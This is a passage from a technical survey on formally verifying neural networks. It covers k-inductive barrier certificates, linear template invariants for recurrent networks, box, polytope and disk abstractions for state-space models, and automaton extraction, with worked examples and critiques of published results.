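For systems with random behaviour, the certificate gives a lower bound on the probability of staying safe. Anand, Murali and colleagues, in *k-Inductive Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Systems*, illustrate this with a system that starts at x = 0.2 and has a 1% chance of ever reaching the unsafe state x = 10. The first step raises x by 0.2 on average. An ordinary certificate may not rise on average, so a linear one would need a slope of zero or less, but it also has to be higher at 10 than at 0.2. No linear function satisfies both conditions. With k =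 3, B = 0.1x + 0.01 works. If B is at most ε at the start and rises by at most c per step on average, the probability of staying safe is at least

1 − kε − k(k − 1)c/2.

With the paper's values ε = 0.05 and c = 0.02, this gives a bound of 0.79. B is only 0.03 at the start, so ε = 0.03 is also valid and improves the bound to 0.85, still below the true value of 0.99. For given ε and c, a larger k weakens the bound, so increasing k helps only if it allows a better certificate. *k-Inductive and Interpolation-Inspired Barrier Certificates for Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2025) extends the approach to certificates made of several functions.

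### Neural certificates and very large k

B can itself be a neural network. In *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems*, Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained neural certificates for four standard control tasks in which a neural controller receives noisy observations. The k-step conditions reduced verification overhead by 25% on average.

Wooding, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics*, worked without a complete model of the system by assuming a list of terms that might appear in its equations and inferring the rest from a single recorded run. For a system with two variables and no controller, they found a certificate with four hidden units that satisfied the conditions for k = 2. The same function failed the ordinary (k = 1) conditions at a state near (0.639, −2), so the k-step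 conditions accept some functions that the ordinary ones reject. A different function might still have satisfied the ordinary conditions for this system.

Solvers limit these methods to small systems and small k. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour, 2026) avoids the solver for monotone systems, in which raising any part of the state or input never lowers any part of the next state. The method divides the states into boxes and simulates k steps from the lowest and highest corners of each box. Every other run from the box stays between these two runs. If B also rises with the state, checking the two corners covers the whole box, and a larger k allows larger boxes.

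One paper proves, in about nine minutes and with k = 50,000, that the density in a model of motorway traffic with 1,000 road sections never exceeds a limit. For a network of 9,000 coupled oscillators, it trains a neural controller together with its certificate in under seven minutes, with k = 2. The speed depends on the system being monotone. The controller must be monotone too, which the paper ensures by using no negative weights. The paper notes that any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one, but it reports results only for systems that are already monotone.

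Alavi and colleagues also prove that every safe monotone system has a monotone certificate for every k, provided that raising any part of an unsafe state leaves it unsafe. The h–c network meets these conditions. Although k-induction on h ≤ 1 fails for every k, the certificate can be a different function from h. For example, the larger of h and 2c never increases, so it works even with k = 1. Finding it requires searching over functions of both h and c.

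## Linear template invariants for recurrent networks

The invariants so far, such as "a ≤ 1 and b ≤ 1", came from inspecting very small networks by hand. An automatic search usually starts from a template, a fixed form for the invariant in which only a few numbers are unknown. For recurrent networks with ReLU units, Jacoby and colleagues used a template that bounds each memory value above and below by multiples of the number of steps taken so far. The unknowns are then two slopes for each unit, one for the upper bound and one for the lower.

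### The snapshot network

The task is to determine whether a recurrent network can produce an unwanted output at any step from 1 to T when its inputs stay within given limits. Unrolling checks this with T copies of the network. Jacoby and colleagues use a single copy, which represents one step at an unspecified time. They turn every memory unit into an ordinary input neuron with the same outgoing weights, and add one more input, t, for the step number. The resulting feedforward network, which they call the snapshot network, has one neuron more than the original, regardless of T.

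Without limits on the memory inputs, a solver could assign them any values. The input condition P therefore combines the original limits on the inputs, the range 1 ≤ t ≤ T, and the invariant, which bounds the memory values at step t. The output condition Q stays the same. If the query has no solution, no run gives an unwanted output in its first T steps. A solution may be a real violation, or it may rely on memory values that no run has at that step.

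The solver treats t as a real number, so it also checks meaningless times such as 2.5. This can cause false alarms but not false proofs. The basic method assumes the conditions on inputs and outputs are the same at every step. An appendix relaxes this to allow, for example, an input between 4t and 5t, or a property about one particular step.

### The accumulator

The toy network with the rule v′ = max(0, v + x) adds up its inputs x, which lie between −3 and 3, and outputs v. The task is to prove that v stays below 16 for the first five steps.

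Let m be the memory input at step t. It holds the value of v from the step before, so at step 1 it is 0. The template is m ≤ α(t − 1), and α = 3 gives a proof:

- Initiation: at t = 1 the bound is 0, and m = 0.
- Consecution: the first query looks for permitted values of x and m with v > 3t. There are none, because m + x ≤ 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t.
- Exclusion: the second query looks for an output of at least 16 with t ≤ 5. There is none, because m ≤ 12 and so v ≤ 15.

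The consecution check does not use the horizon t ≤ 5, so v can rise by at most 3 per step for as long as the network runs. The horizon is needed only to prove the property, because a rising bound eventually passes any fixed limit, here at step 6.

### Searching for the slope

For a single memory unit, Jacoby and colleagues find α by binary search. If α is too small, the first query returns a counterexample to induction. If α is too large, the bound is inductive but may be too weak for the second query. Starting from the range −16 to 16, the search for the accumulator goes as follows:

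| Slope tried | Inductive? | Largest output allowed at step 5 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | – | too small |
| 8 | yes | 35 | too large |
| 4 | yes | 19 | too large |
| 2 | no | – | too small |
| 3 | yes | 15 | property proved |

The largest output allowed at step 5 is 4α + 3, so any slope α with 3 ≤ α < 3.25 would have worked. The search stops if the remaining range shrinks below a preset width without a proof. In that case, either the property is false or its proof needs an invariant of another form.

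When a network has several recurrent layers with one memory unit each, the search proceeds layer by layer, using the bounds already proved for earlier layers. The appendix illustrates this with a second accumulator, w, which adds up the values of v. The property is that the output stays below 60 for five steps, which is true because w is at most 3 + 6 + 9 + 12 + 15 = 45.

The appendix bounds w's memory by 9(t − 1). This bound is correct for all five steps, but it is not inductive. At step 4 it allows a memory value of 27, and v can be 12, so w could reach 39, which exceeds the next bound of 36. The smallest slope that passes at step 4 is 12, but then w could reach 48 + 15 = 63 at step 5. The largest possible w grows with the square of time, so no slope is both large enough to be inductive and small enough to prove the property.

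### Several units in one layer

Units in the same layer feed into one another, so their bounds have to hold together. Jacoby and colleagues give the example

v₁′ = ReLU(v₁ + v₂ − x), v₂′ = ReLU(−v₁ + v₂ + x),

with x between −3 and 3 and a horizon of three steps. Suppose we try an upper slope of 8 for v₁ and 0 for v₂. The first bound passes, since 8(t − 1) + 3 ≤ 8t. The second fails, because v₂ can be 3 after one step.

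Raising the second slope to 3 repairs the second bound but breaks the first. At step 3 the memory values can now be 16 and 6, so v₁ could be 16 + 6 + 3 = 25 when its bound is 24. Raising the first slope to 9 makes both bounds inductive up to the horizon. (Jacoby and colleagues raise the second slope only to 2, which is not enough, because 2(t − 1) + 3 is more than 2t.)

Adjusting one slope at a time can take many rounds, so they find all the slopes of a layer together with a MILP. Write α₁ and α₂ for the two upper slopes. The conditions in the example are

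(α₁ + α₂)(t − 1) + 3 ≤ α₁t and α₂(t − 1) + 3 ≤ α₂t.

The conditions are linear in the slopes when t is fixed, but would contain products of unknowns if t were a variable. The MILP therefore contains a separate copy of them for each step from 1 to T. It minimises the sum of the upper slopes minus the sum of the lower ones, which here gives slopes of 9 and 3. If no slopes satisfy the conditions, the solver reports this. The feedforward verifier checks any candidate invariant independently, so a numerical error in the MILP should not lead to a false proof.

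If the bounds are inductive but too weak for the property, the program requires every slope to tighten by a small amount and solves again. The MILP grows with the horizon, but it covers one layer at a time instead of the whole network, and it was never the bottleneck in the experiments. For very long horizons, the paper suggests including only some of the steps and adding others if the verifier rejects the result.

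Unlike the single accumulator, the two-unit example needs a first slope that grows with the number of steps T. The slope must be at least 3T, which is 9 for three steps and 60 for twenty, so an invariant found for one horizon may fail at a longer one. The bound is also loose. After three steps it allows v₁ to be 27, although the true maximum is 9, because separate bounds do not capture that the two units cannot both be large.

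### Results on speaker recognition

Jacoby and colleagues implemented the method in a tool called RnnVerify, which passes its queries to the feedforward verifier Marabou. They tested it on networks that identify which of 20 people is speaking. Each of the six main networks had about 220 neurons: 40 inputs, one or two recurrent layers with 2 to 8 units each, five ordinary layers of 32 units, and 20 outputs.

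The experiments used 25 random inputs, each held constant over time. The task was to check whether changing every input number by up to 0.01 at each step could make the second-placed speaker overtake the first at the last step. With horizons from 2 to 20, this gave 2,850 queries.

RnnVerify proved 1,919 of the 2,850 queries (67%) and was inconclusive on the other 931. The median time was 5.39 seconds and the average was 48.67 seconds, with one query taking 5,701 seconds. Checking whether candidate invariants were inductive took 85% of the runtime, so a faster feedforward verifier would speed up the whole method.

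The comparison with RNSVerify, the unrolling tool, used a seventh, smaller network. For a horizon of 180 steps, RnnVerify finished in 2.5 seconds, while RNSVerify had not produced an answer after 24 hours. RnnVerify is faster because its snapshot network has a fixed size.

Success depended heavily on the size of the recurrent layers. The next table gives the number of proofs out of 25. Its last column shows the results that Tran and colleagues later obtained on the same networks using approximate star sets.

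| Recurrent units | RnnVerify, 2 steps | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | Star sets, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 23 |
| 2 + 2 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 9 |
| 4 | 25 | 25 | 14 | 12 | 25 |
| 4 + 2 | 25 | 19 | 16 | 15 | 18 |
| 4 + 4 | 25 | 25 | 8 | 8 | 21 |
| 8 | 25 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 17 |

Tran and colleagues tested the stronger property that no other speaker could come first, so a proof of it also proves the property that RnnVerify tried to prove. For the network with a single layer of 8 units, at least 15 of the 23 inconclusive results at 20 steps therefore concerned true properties that the template could not establish, as did all 13 for the network with 4 units.

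The star sets gave proofs for 2,463 of the 2,850 queries. Tran and colleagues report a total of 2,191 proofs for RnnVerify in their own runs, but their results for the individual networks add up to 1,918, almost exactly the original figure.

Tran and colleagues also question whether RnnVerify's proofs are correct. On the small network, RnnVerify had reported all 25 inputs as robust for every horizon up to 20, but their exact analysis found that the answer could change for 12 of them at 20 steps. This may be because the two analyses checked different questions, since a speaker in third place or lower could overtake the first. RNSVerify, which is exact, had given the same answer as RnnVerify on every query in the original comparison. It is harder to explain why RnnVerify still reported all 25 inputs as robust when Tran and colleagues raised the permitted change from 0.01 to 1. Jacoby and colleagues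 attribute a few irregular results to numerical instability in their solvers. These doubts don't affect the argument for the method, but they make the 67% less certain than a count of proofs would normally be.

### A constant bound for a leaky unit

RnnVerify generally proved fewer properties at longer horizons. Jacoby and colleagues explain that the linear bounds keep growing, whereas the neurons' values typically do not. A small change to the accumulator reproduces the effect:

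h′ = max(0, 0.5h + x),

with x again between −3 and 3 and h starting at 0. This unit is "leaky" because it loses half its stored value at each step. The first step can take h to 3, so the slope of a linear bound must be at least 3, and a slope of 3 is inductive. But the largest possible value after n steps is 6(1 − 2⁻ⁿ), which levels off:

| Steps taken | Largest possible h | Linear bound |
|---|---|---|
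| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 6 |
| 5 | 5.81 | 15 |
| 10 | 5.99 | 30 |
| 20 | just under 6 | 60 |

A constant bound works much better. If h ≤ 6, then 0.5h + x ≤ 3 + 3 = 6, so h ≤ 6 is inductive, and the proof does not depend on the step number or a horizon. This bound is enough to show that the output stays below 16 at every step, whereas the linear bound is enough only up to step 9.

No constant smaller than 6 is inductive, because a bound H must satisfy 0.5H + 3 ≤ H. For the accumulator, the condition would be H + 3 ≤ H, which no number satisfies. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives the general formula for a linear unit h′ = ah + u. If a is fixed between 0 and 1 and u lies between −r and r, then h stays within r/(1 − a) of zero. With a = 0.5 and r = 3, this bound is 6.

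A template with both a slope and a constant, m ≤ α(t − 1) + β, would cover both units, with α = 3 and β = 0 for the accumulator and α = 0 and β = 6 for the leaky unit. Jacoby and colleagues chose bounds proportional to time mainly because feedforward verifiers readily accept linear constraints, and this form is also linear. The search would have to find one more number for each bound.

Some units cannot be bounded by either form. If the accumulator multiplied its stored value by 1.5 at each step, any linear bound would fail by step 3, where a memory value of 2α could lead to 3α + 3, which exceeds the bound of 3α. The largest possible value of such a unit grows exponentially, so its bound would have to grow exponentially too.

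### Richer templates and gated cells

There has been little further work on templates for recurrent networks. Jacoby and colleagues planned to try more expressive invariants and suggested that their method could extend to LSTMs and GRUs, another kind of gated cell. Amir and colleagues, including Katz, instead searched for bounds on feedforward controllers. Hosseini and colleagues use inductive invariants without a horizon for recurrent agents, and their definitions allow LSTMs, but their experiments use plain recurrent networks. Zhang and Xu (2026), in *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, avoid invariants and compute the reachable states of ReLU networks exactly for a finite number of steps.

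Some bounds for an LSTM need no search at all. The cell stores a value c, which it updates by

c′ = f·c + i·g,

where the gates f and i lie between 0 and 1 and g lies between −1 and 1. The size of c can therefore grow by at most 1 per step, which is a linear template with slope 1. If the gate f never exceeds 0.9, the cell behaves like a leaky unit and c stays between −10 and 10 for all time. The cell's output is another gate times tanh(c), so it always lies between −1 and 1. But the slope of 1 and the range of the output are the same for every LSTM, whatever its weights, so they are often too weak to prove anything about a particular one.

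Tighter bounds depend on what the gates do, and the gates depend on the cell's previous output. A consecution check must then handle products of smooth functions, which a solver for ReLU networks cannot represent exactly. Accurate approximations of these products can be large. *Automated Functional Decomposition for Hybrid Zonotope Over-approximations with Application to LSTM Networks* (Glunt, Siefert and colleagues, 2025) encloses one step of an LSTM with five units and a single input in a union of 681 polytopes, using 4,295 binary variables. That calculation varied only the input and fixed the stored values, but an induction check would have to vary both.

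Other work on LSTMs follows sets of states through an input sequence of given length. *Formal Verification of Long Short-Term Memory based Audio Classifiers* (2023), for example, uses star sets to test the robustness of networks that classify sounds. Xie and Alanwar leave open whether any family of sets with a fixed description size is precise enough to bound gated cells at every step.

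## Iterating sets of states until they stop growing

A template search guesses an invariant and tests it, but a verifier can also compute one from the loop itself. The verifier starts with the set of initial states, adds every state that can follow a state in the set, and repeats. If a round adds nothing new, the set is a fixed point. No step leaves it, so it is an inductive invariant.

Take the two-unit network from the first section, with the rule a′ = ReLU(b), b′ = ReLU(0.5a). Its run from (1, 0) never repeats a state, so a verifier that adds exact states never finishes. Suppose it keeps a box instead, which is a lower and an upper bound for each number. The smallest box that contains (1, 0) and the next state, (0, 0.5), is

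0 ≤ a ≤ 1, 0 ≤ b ≤ 0.5.

From any state in this box, a′ and b′ are both between 0 and 0.5, so the next round adds no new states. The iteration has found a limit on b without a human suggesting one.

The box includes states that the network never reaches, such as (1, 0.5), and this looseness lets the iteration finish. A verifier's abstract domain is the family of shapes it uses to enclose sets of states. Boxes are among the simplest of these shapes. Others include disks, zonotopes and polytopes.

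### Widening

Boxes do not always stop growing. For the leaky unit h′ = max(0, 0.5h + x), with x between −3 and 3, successive rounds raise the upper bound to 3, 4.5, 5.25 and so on, approaching 6 but never reaching it.

Widening forces the iteration to end by moving a growing bound further than the calculation requires. For example, the verifier could move it to the next number in the list 10, 100, 1,000, ∞. The first round raises the bound on h from 0 to 3, so widening sets it to 10. From h ≤ 10 the next value is at most 0.5·10 + 3 = 8, which is less than 10, so h ≤ 10 is inductive. Applying the step again without widening then tightens the bound to 8, 7, 6.5 and so on. Each of these bounds is also inductive, so the verifier can stop at any point and still have a proof.

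For the accumulator h′ = max(0, h + x), the same procedure tries 10, 100 and 1,000, finds that each can grow by 3, and correctly ends with h ≥ 0 and no upper bound. But widening can overshoot a useful bound. If the list contained only ∞, the leaky unit's bound would jump past 6 to ∞ and stay there, since half of ∞ is still ∞. Widening guarantees that the search ends, but the result may be too weak to prove the property.

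### Polytope invariants for a decision-making task

Zhang, Shinn and colleagues built invariants this way in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks via Reachability Analysis* (2020), for a network that performs a task from neuroscience. Dots move across a screen in random directions with an overall drift to the left or right, and the subject has to report which. At each step, the network receives a noisy number whose sign indicates the direction, and a second input that signals when to answer. It has 7 hidden units and runs for 110 steps: 10 of waiting, 50 of evidence and 50 of answering. It counts as having made a choice if its last ten outputs are all at least 0.5 or all at most −0.5.

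The first property was that if all the evidence lies within a given range on one side of zero, the network chooses that side. Zhang and colleagues tracked the possible hidden states exactly, as a collection of polytopes (regions with flat faces). The number of polytopes can grow exponentially, as with exact star sets.

To limit this growth, they tried to turn individual polytopes into invariants. They computed where one step takes a polytope P. If the result was not inside P, they enlarged P to include it and tried again, until P either became inductive or touched the unsafe region. If P touched the unsafe region, they went back to the exact result of one step and started again from there. Once a polytope is inductive and safe, the verifier no longer has to follow the states inside it.

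Whether the iteration ends, and how precise its result is, depends on how P is enlarged. The standard widening for polytopes guarantees that the iteration ends, but each use removes constraints or adds a dimension, which Zhang and colleagues considered potentially too coarse. The convex hull, the smallest convex region that contains both sets, is precise but takes a lot of computation, and the iteration may never end. Zhang and colleagues instead kept the direction of every face and moved each face outward just far enough to contain both sets. The first polytope therefore acts as a template whose directions are computed rather than chosen by a person. This method is not guaranteed to finish either. On the leaky unit it would produce the same endless sequence 3, 4.5, 5.25, and so on.

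The network's inputs differ between the evidence phase and the answering phase, so each invariant applies to only one phase. An invariant for the answering phase would still hold if that phase ran longer, although the experiments needed only 50 steps.

The table shows how many of 30 ranges of evidence each method settled within 100 minutes. Twenty-seven of the ranges satisfied the property and three violated it. The first row covers the ranges that simple interval bounds could settle. The star-set methods come from another tool, NNV.

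| Ranges of evidence | Exact polytopes | Polytopes with invariants | Exact star sets | Approximate star sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (19) | 19 | 19 | 16 | 19 |
| Hard, positive (8) | 4 | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| Hard, negative (3) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| All (30) | 23 | 27 | 19 | 25 |

On the hard positive ranges, the main obstacle was the number of polytopes, and invariants helped by making it unnecessary to follow many of them. The problem on the hard negative ranges was that the polytopes became complicated, with 100,000 faces within the first 15 steps. Star sets do not store the faces and settled these cases in half a second.

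A second property was that one strong piece of contrary evidence does not change the choice. The sudden jump disturbs the hidden state and spreads out the reachable set, so both kinds of growth occur at once. The invariant method settled 23 of 48 cases and exact star sets settled 29. Zhang and colleagues also tried SPACER, a general model checker that uses exact fractions instead of rounded numbers, which could prove versions of the first property but took more than 20 hours. These results are for a network with seven hidden units, which suggests that exact shapes alone will not work for large networks.

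### Invariants over the plant and the memory

For a controller with memory, an invariant has to cover both the plant and the hidden state. In *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, Hosseini and Lomuscio (2023) proposed using the plant's safe region as the invariant. Their algorithm works backwards through the layers to find a set of possible hidden states. From this set it computes a set of actions that, they argue, includes everything the controller could do while the plant is in the safe region. It then checks that none of these actions can take the plant out of the region. They reported no experiments.

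As published, the final check pairs every plant state with every action in the set, including actions the controller would never take in that state. In the room-temperature example, this gives a range of −1.7 to 1.7, the same as adding the ranges of x, u and d separately. The check would therefore reject the interval from −1 to 1, even though that interval is inductive.

Hosseini and colleagues avoid this by pairing each plant state with a hidden state and moving sets of these pairs forward. They run two searches at once.

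The minimal search starts from the initial pairs and computes which pairs can be reached after one step, two steps and so on. If the newest set lies entirely inside the earlier ones, their union is the smallest inductive invariant. If this invariant contains a bad state, the property is false, provided that the calculation is exact.

The maximal search starts from all pairs, reachable or not, and moves them forward in the same way. After t steps, its set contains every pair the system could be in t steps after starting anywhere. If this set contains no bad state, and the runs from the real initial states are safe up to step t, the property holds for all time. Despite its name, the search may find an invariant smaller than the largest one that would prove the property.

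The two searches behave differently on the leaky unit. Suppose h can be anything from 0 to 20 and the property is h ≤ 7. The minimal search never ends, because its upper bound keeps rising towards 6 without reaching it. The maximal search lowers the upper bound from 20 to 13, 9.5, 7.75 and 6.875, which proves the property after four steps. The bound falls because the starting value of h has less effect at each step. If the property were h ≤ 6, which is also true, both searches would run forever, one approaching 6 from below and the other from above.

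The network h′ = 0.5h + c, c′ = c from the section on k-induction is the opposite case. It starts at (0, 0) and stays there, so the minimal search finishes after one step. The maximal search never succeeds if c can start above 0.5, since c never changes.

### The Cart Pole results

Hosseini and colleagues tested the searches on Cart Pole, a simulated cart that must balance a pole by moving left and right. The property was that the pole's angle never exceeds a limit and the cart never moves more than 1 unit from the centre. They allowed up to nine rounds and 10,000 seconds. The paper reports the following outcomes for three controllers, with the round in which each successful search ended.

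| Controller | Limit π/40 | π/30 | π/20 | π/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 units | violated | violated | violated | violated |
| 32 units | minimal invariant, round 3 | timeout | stopped in round 8 | timeout |
| Two layers of 16 | maximal invariant, round 1 | maximal invariant, round 1 | maximal invariant, round 1 | minimal invariant, round 2 |

The results in the second row are inconsistent. A proof that the angle never exceeds π/40 also proves the three looser limits. The minimal search compares sets of pairs without using the limit, so the invariant it found in round 3 should have appeared in every column. Instead, two searches timed out and the one for π/20 stopped in round 8 after 7,571 seconds. In the published algorithm, a search that stops early without an invariant has found a violation, which would contradict the proof for π/40.

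In the third row, a maximal invariant in round 1 would mean, under the published algorithm, that every state satisfies the property before any step. But in the paper the cart can be up to 4.8 units from the centre, and the property allows only 1. The task description is also not quite consistent, since it puts the vertical pole at an angle of π/2 but limits the angle to at most 2π/15.

The table may contain errors, or the program may differ from the published algorithm. Either way, these results are weak evidence that the two larger controllers are safe, although the argument for the algorithm is sound. The guarantees would also concern a simplified plant, because Hosseini and colleagues replaced the sines and cosines in Cart Pole's equations with piecewise-linear approximations that a MILP solver could handle. A proof about the simplified plant holds for the original equations only if it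 also accounts for the approximation error.

### The invariant interval of one channel

Exact sets become too complicated for long iterations, so many verifiers keep to one simple shape. Xie and Alanwar investigated when boxes stay precise enough to be useful however long the input is. Their main subjects are state-space models such as Mamba, which read a text one token at a time and keep a hidden state of fixed size. Each number in that state is a channel, with the update

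h′ = ah + u,

where a and u depend on the input. The decay factor a lies between 0 and 1 and determines how quickly the channel forgets.

If the input may vary, a and u may vary too. Suppose a is within s of a₀, u is within v of u₀, and h is within r of c. The next value then differs from a₀c + u₀ by

(a − a₀)c + a(h − c) + (u − u₀).

The three terms are at most s|c|, (a₀ + s)r and v in size. The interval's centre and radius therefore change by the rule

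c′ = a₀c + u₀, r′ = (a₀ + s)r + s|c| + v.

If a₀ + s is below 1, repeated steps converge, and we can calculate the limit directly by setting c′ = c and r′ = r:

c = u₀/(1 − a₀), r = (s|c| + v)/(1 − a₀ − s).

For example, if a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and u between 0.5 and 1.5, the centre is 1/0.5 = 2 and the radius is (0.1·2 + 0.5)/0.4 = 1.75, so the interval runs from 0.25 to 3.75. The largest possible next value is 0.6·3.75 + 1.5, exactly 3.75. The smallest is 0.6, so the lower bound of 0.25 is slightly loose. The formula gives this interval directly, without iteration or widening.

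This interval satisfies consecution but not initiation, because the hidden state starts at 0, outside it. The interval describes the channel after an unlimited number of steps. Extending it to [0, 3.75] gives an inductive invariant that covers runs of every length.

### Why boxes grow when the system shrinks

The calculation above worked because each channel evolves on its own. Xie and Alanwar give an example with two linked numbers, in which the state h is multiplied at every step by the matrix

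U = 0.6·[[1, 1], [−1, 1]],

and the input then adds the same amount, between −0.5ε and 0.5ε, to both. Multiplying by U rotates the state by 45 degrees and shortens it to about 0.85 times its length. The system is therefore a contraction: the effects of old inputs fade, and the state never gets further than 4.67ε from zero.

We now enclose the states in a square that extends r to each side of zero. The next value of the first number is 0.6 times the sum of the two, plus the input, so it can be as large as 1.2r + 0.5ε. The second number has the same bound. The square therefore grows by 20% at every step, even without new input. Each step shrinks the square but also rotates it by 45 degrees, and the new upright square has to be √2 times as wide as the rotated one to contain it, which more than cancels the shrinking.

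This is the wrapping effect. It does not occur with a disk, because rotating a disk leaves it unchanged. Each step multiplies the disk's radius by 0.85, and the input adds 0.71ε.

| Steps | Box, half-width | Disk, radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5ε | 0.71ε |
| 10 | 13ε | 3.8ε |
| 50 | 23,000ε | 4.7ε |
| 100 | 207,000,000ε | 4.7ε |

A better search would not find a finite invariant box for this system, because none exists. If a box with half-widths p and q were invariant, both p and q would have to be at least 0.6(p + q) + 0.5ε. Adding the two conditions gives p + q ≥ 1.2(p + q) + ε, which is impossible. Widening could therefore only end with infinite bounds.

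### Three kinds of recurrence

Xie and Alanwar distinguish three cases according to how the network updates its state.

In Mamba and some simpler models, each channel is multiplied by its own nonnegative number, as in the one-channel formula. Nothing rotates, so boxes lose no precision from one step to the next, apart from what the verifier already loses when it computes the ranges of a and u. The test used ten trained models that classify film reviews, with up to 4,096 tokens of neutral text placed before the review. Looseness was measured as the ratio of the loss of confidence that the boxes allowed to the loss that the model's actual sensitivity would cause. For the median review, this ratio ranged from about 500 to 178,000, so the boxes were very loose. But they did not get much looser with length, since the ratio changed by a factor of between 0.69 and 1.06 as the neutral text grew from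 256 to 4,096 tokens.

Other state-space models multiply each channel by a complex number, which rotates a pair of real numbers as well as scaling it. If the scaling factor is m and the angle is θ, boxes grow or shrink by

m·(|cos θ| + |sin θ|)

at each step. For a channel with a long memory, m is close to 1, and a small rotation is enough to make boxes diverge. With m = 0.99, one degree per step gives a factor of 1.007. Disks lose at most a factor of π/2, about 1.57, compared with the true radius of the reachable set, however many steps there are. This guarantee assumes that the multipliers do not depend on the input.

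In the experiment on two such models, boxes gave a looseness ratio of about 10⁶⁵ for the review alone. With 1,024 or more tokens of added text, the bounds were too large for the computer to represent on almost every review. With disks, on the same models and reviews, the ratio stayed near 6,000, and the verifier certified 89% of reviews for one model and 93.5% for the other at infinite length. The choice of shape therefore matters, but these certificates would not protect against a real attack, because they allow only tiny changes, of about 10⁻⁸, to the numbers that represent each token.

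LSTMs and GRUs are harder because their gates depend on the hidden state. Xie and Alanwar constructed a two-unit LSTM in which the effect of the past decays geometrically and the true range of outputs shrinks in proportion to the range of inputs. Yet the computed box grows to a width of at least 0.94, however small the input range is. The box cannot diverge, because an LSTM's outputs lie between −1 and 1, but it ends up covering almost half that range. Making the input range ten times smaller only delays this growth by a roughly constant number of steps.

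Trained LSTMs and GRUs behaved similarly. Xie and Alanwar changed a single token and measured the largest change the verifier could prove harmless. With boxes, moving the token 16 steps further back reduced that size by a factor of at least 8,000, and from 128 steps back the verifier could not prove any change harmless. The boxes expanded even though the networks contracted on the median review, which means the true effect of an old token was fading.

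Zonotopes, which are polytopes built from line segments, did better. One segment can affect several numbers at once, which preserves some of the links between them. On most reviews, zonotopes with up to 2,048 segments could still certify changes a tenth as large as those for an adjacent token up to 128 steps back for the GRUs and 512 for the LSTMs. Using more segments extended this distance but required more computation. The method therefore allows longer proofs but doesn't provide an invariant for every length.

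### Certificates for any number of copies

An unlimited context can contain any text, so Xie and Alanwar first considered a block of text that repeats. Each copy may vary in its own way within the permitted limits. One pass through the block is a contraction in every channel, as a single step is, so the formula for a single step extends to the whole block. The intervals for one layer are the input ranges for the next. The amount of computation does not depend on the number of copies.

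They derived two certificates, which correspond to the two intervals in the one-channel example. One describes only the limit after infinitely many copies and doesn't apply to any finite number. For changes of 10⁻⁸, it certified between 84% and 93.5% of reviews for the ordinary models with nonnegative multipliers. The other also includes the starting state and applies to every number of copies, including zero, but it certified at most 0.5% of reviews.

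The difference is large because the second set has to cover everything from the starting state to the limit in every channel. It also includes combinations that never occur, with one channel near its start and another near its limit, and the verifier has to rule out a wrong answer for these too.

### Slow channels and what training misses

Training can make a model easier to certify by penalising wide boxes. The usual method computes the boxes on texts of limited length, and for Mamba and the simplified gated network minGRU this leaves a loophole. In these models, everything a channel receives is scaled down as its decay factor a approaches 1. A simple version is

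h′ = ah + (1 − a)w, with w between −1 and 1.

After n steps the radius of the interval is 1 − aⁿ, which approaches 1 for every a below 1. With a = 0.99, the radius after 512 tokens is 0.99. With a = 0.9999, it is 0.05. Training on 512-token texts can therefore reduce the penalty by slowing the channel, without narrowing the interval for an infinite context. In a layer without the factor 1 − a, slowing a channel widens the interval even on short texts, so it does not reduce the penalty.

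Xie and Alanwar found this effect in practice. In their first training study, Mamba and minGRU models lost their certificates for infinite contexts, and most of the failures caused by wide intervals came from channels whose memory was longer than the 512-token training texts. The training schedule also contributed, since Mamba kept 78.5% of its certificates when only the schedule was made gentler.

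The remedy is to compute the penalty at the fixed point, or on the set that covers every number of copies. minGRU models trained with the second penalty, and with each channel's memory limited to about 512 tokens, were correct on 83.7% of unaltered reviews. For 72.2% of reviews, the answer was certified for every number of copies of the context, even if near-synonyms replaced any of the words. That is 2.8 percentage points below the figure for the review alone. With the ordinary models, no answers were certified against synonyms. For Mamba, the same approach kept 99% of the certificates, but accuracy fell below 78% in two of three training runs.

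These models achieve their guarantees partly by forgetting. After another 4,096 neutral words, Xie and Alanwar could detect no trace of the review in the hidden state in any of three runs. minGRU models without the extra penalty and the memory limit still retained a trace in two of three runs. On a separate task that requires memory, only a limit of 2,048 tokens, twice as long as the task needed, preserved both the certificates and most of the memory. A model that must remember indefinitely could not use such a limit.

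The guarantees cover a narrow range of contexts. Xie and Alanwar also tried to certify every context made from a given set of tokens, in any order and of any length. This worked for 75.7% of reviews with minGRU and 85.5% with Mamba when the set contained a single neutral token, but for none when it contained 8 or 64 tokens. All the models were far smaller than practical language models, with two layers of width 64, and had no pretraining. The certificates also assume exact real arithmetic, so rounding in a deployed model could in principle change a certified answer.

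## Replacing a recurrent network by a finite automaton

A recurrent network's hidden state can take infinitely many values, so verifiers usually have to approximate the set of states it can reach. A finite automaton has a fixed number of states, so a program can list every state it can reach on inputs of any length. If a small automaton behaves like the network, a verifier can check the automaton instead. Whether the result also holds for the network depends on how closely the two match.

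### Exact answers for a finite machine

A deterministic finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time. It has an initial state, a table that gives the next state for each state and symbol, and a set of accepting states. It accepts a string if it is in an accepting state after the last symbol. A recurrent network that classifies strings as "accept" or "reject" does the same task with a vector as its state.

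The fifth Tomita grammar is the set of strings of 0s and 1s that contain an even number of each. It is one of seven small languages that researchers use to test extraction methods. A finite automaton can recognise it with four states, ee, oe, eo and oo, where the letters show whether the numbers of 0s and 1s read so far are even or odd. The only accepting state is ee.

Suppose the property is that every accepted string has even length. A model checker pairs the automaton with a second one that tracks whether the length is even or odd, and searches from the initial pair. It reaches four of the eight possible pairs: (ee, even), (oe, odd), (eo, odd) and (oo, even). It never reaches the bad pair, (ee, odd), so the property holds for strings of every length. The four reachable pairs form an inductive invariant, which the search found without a template or widening.

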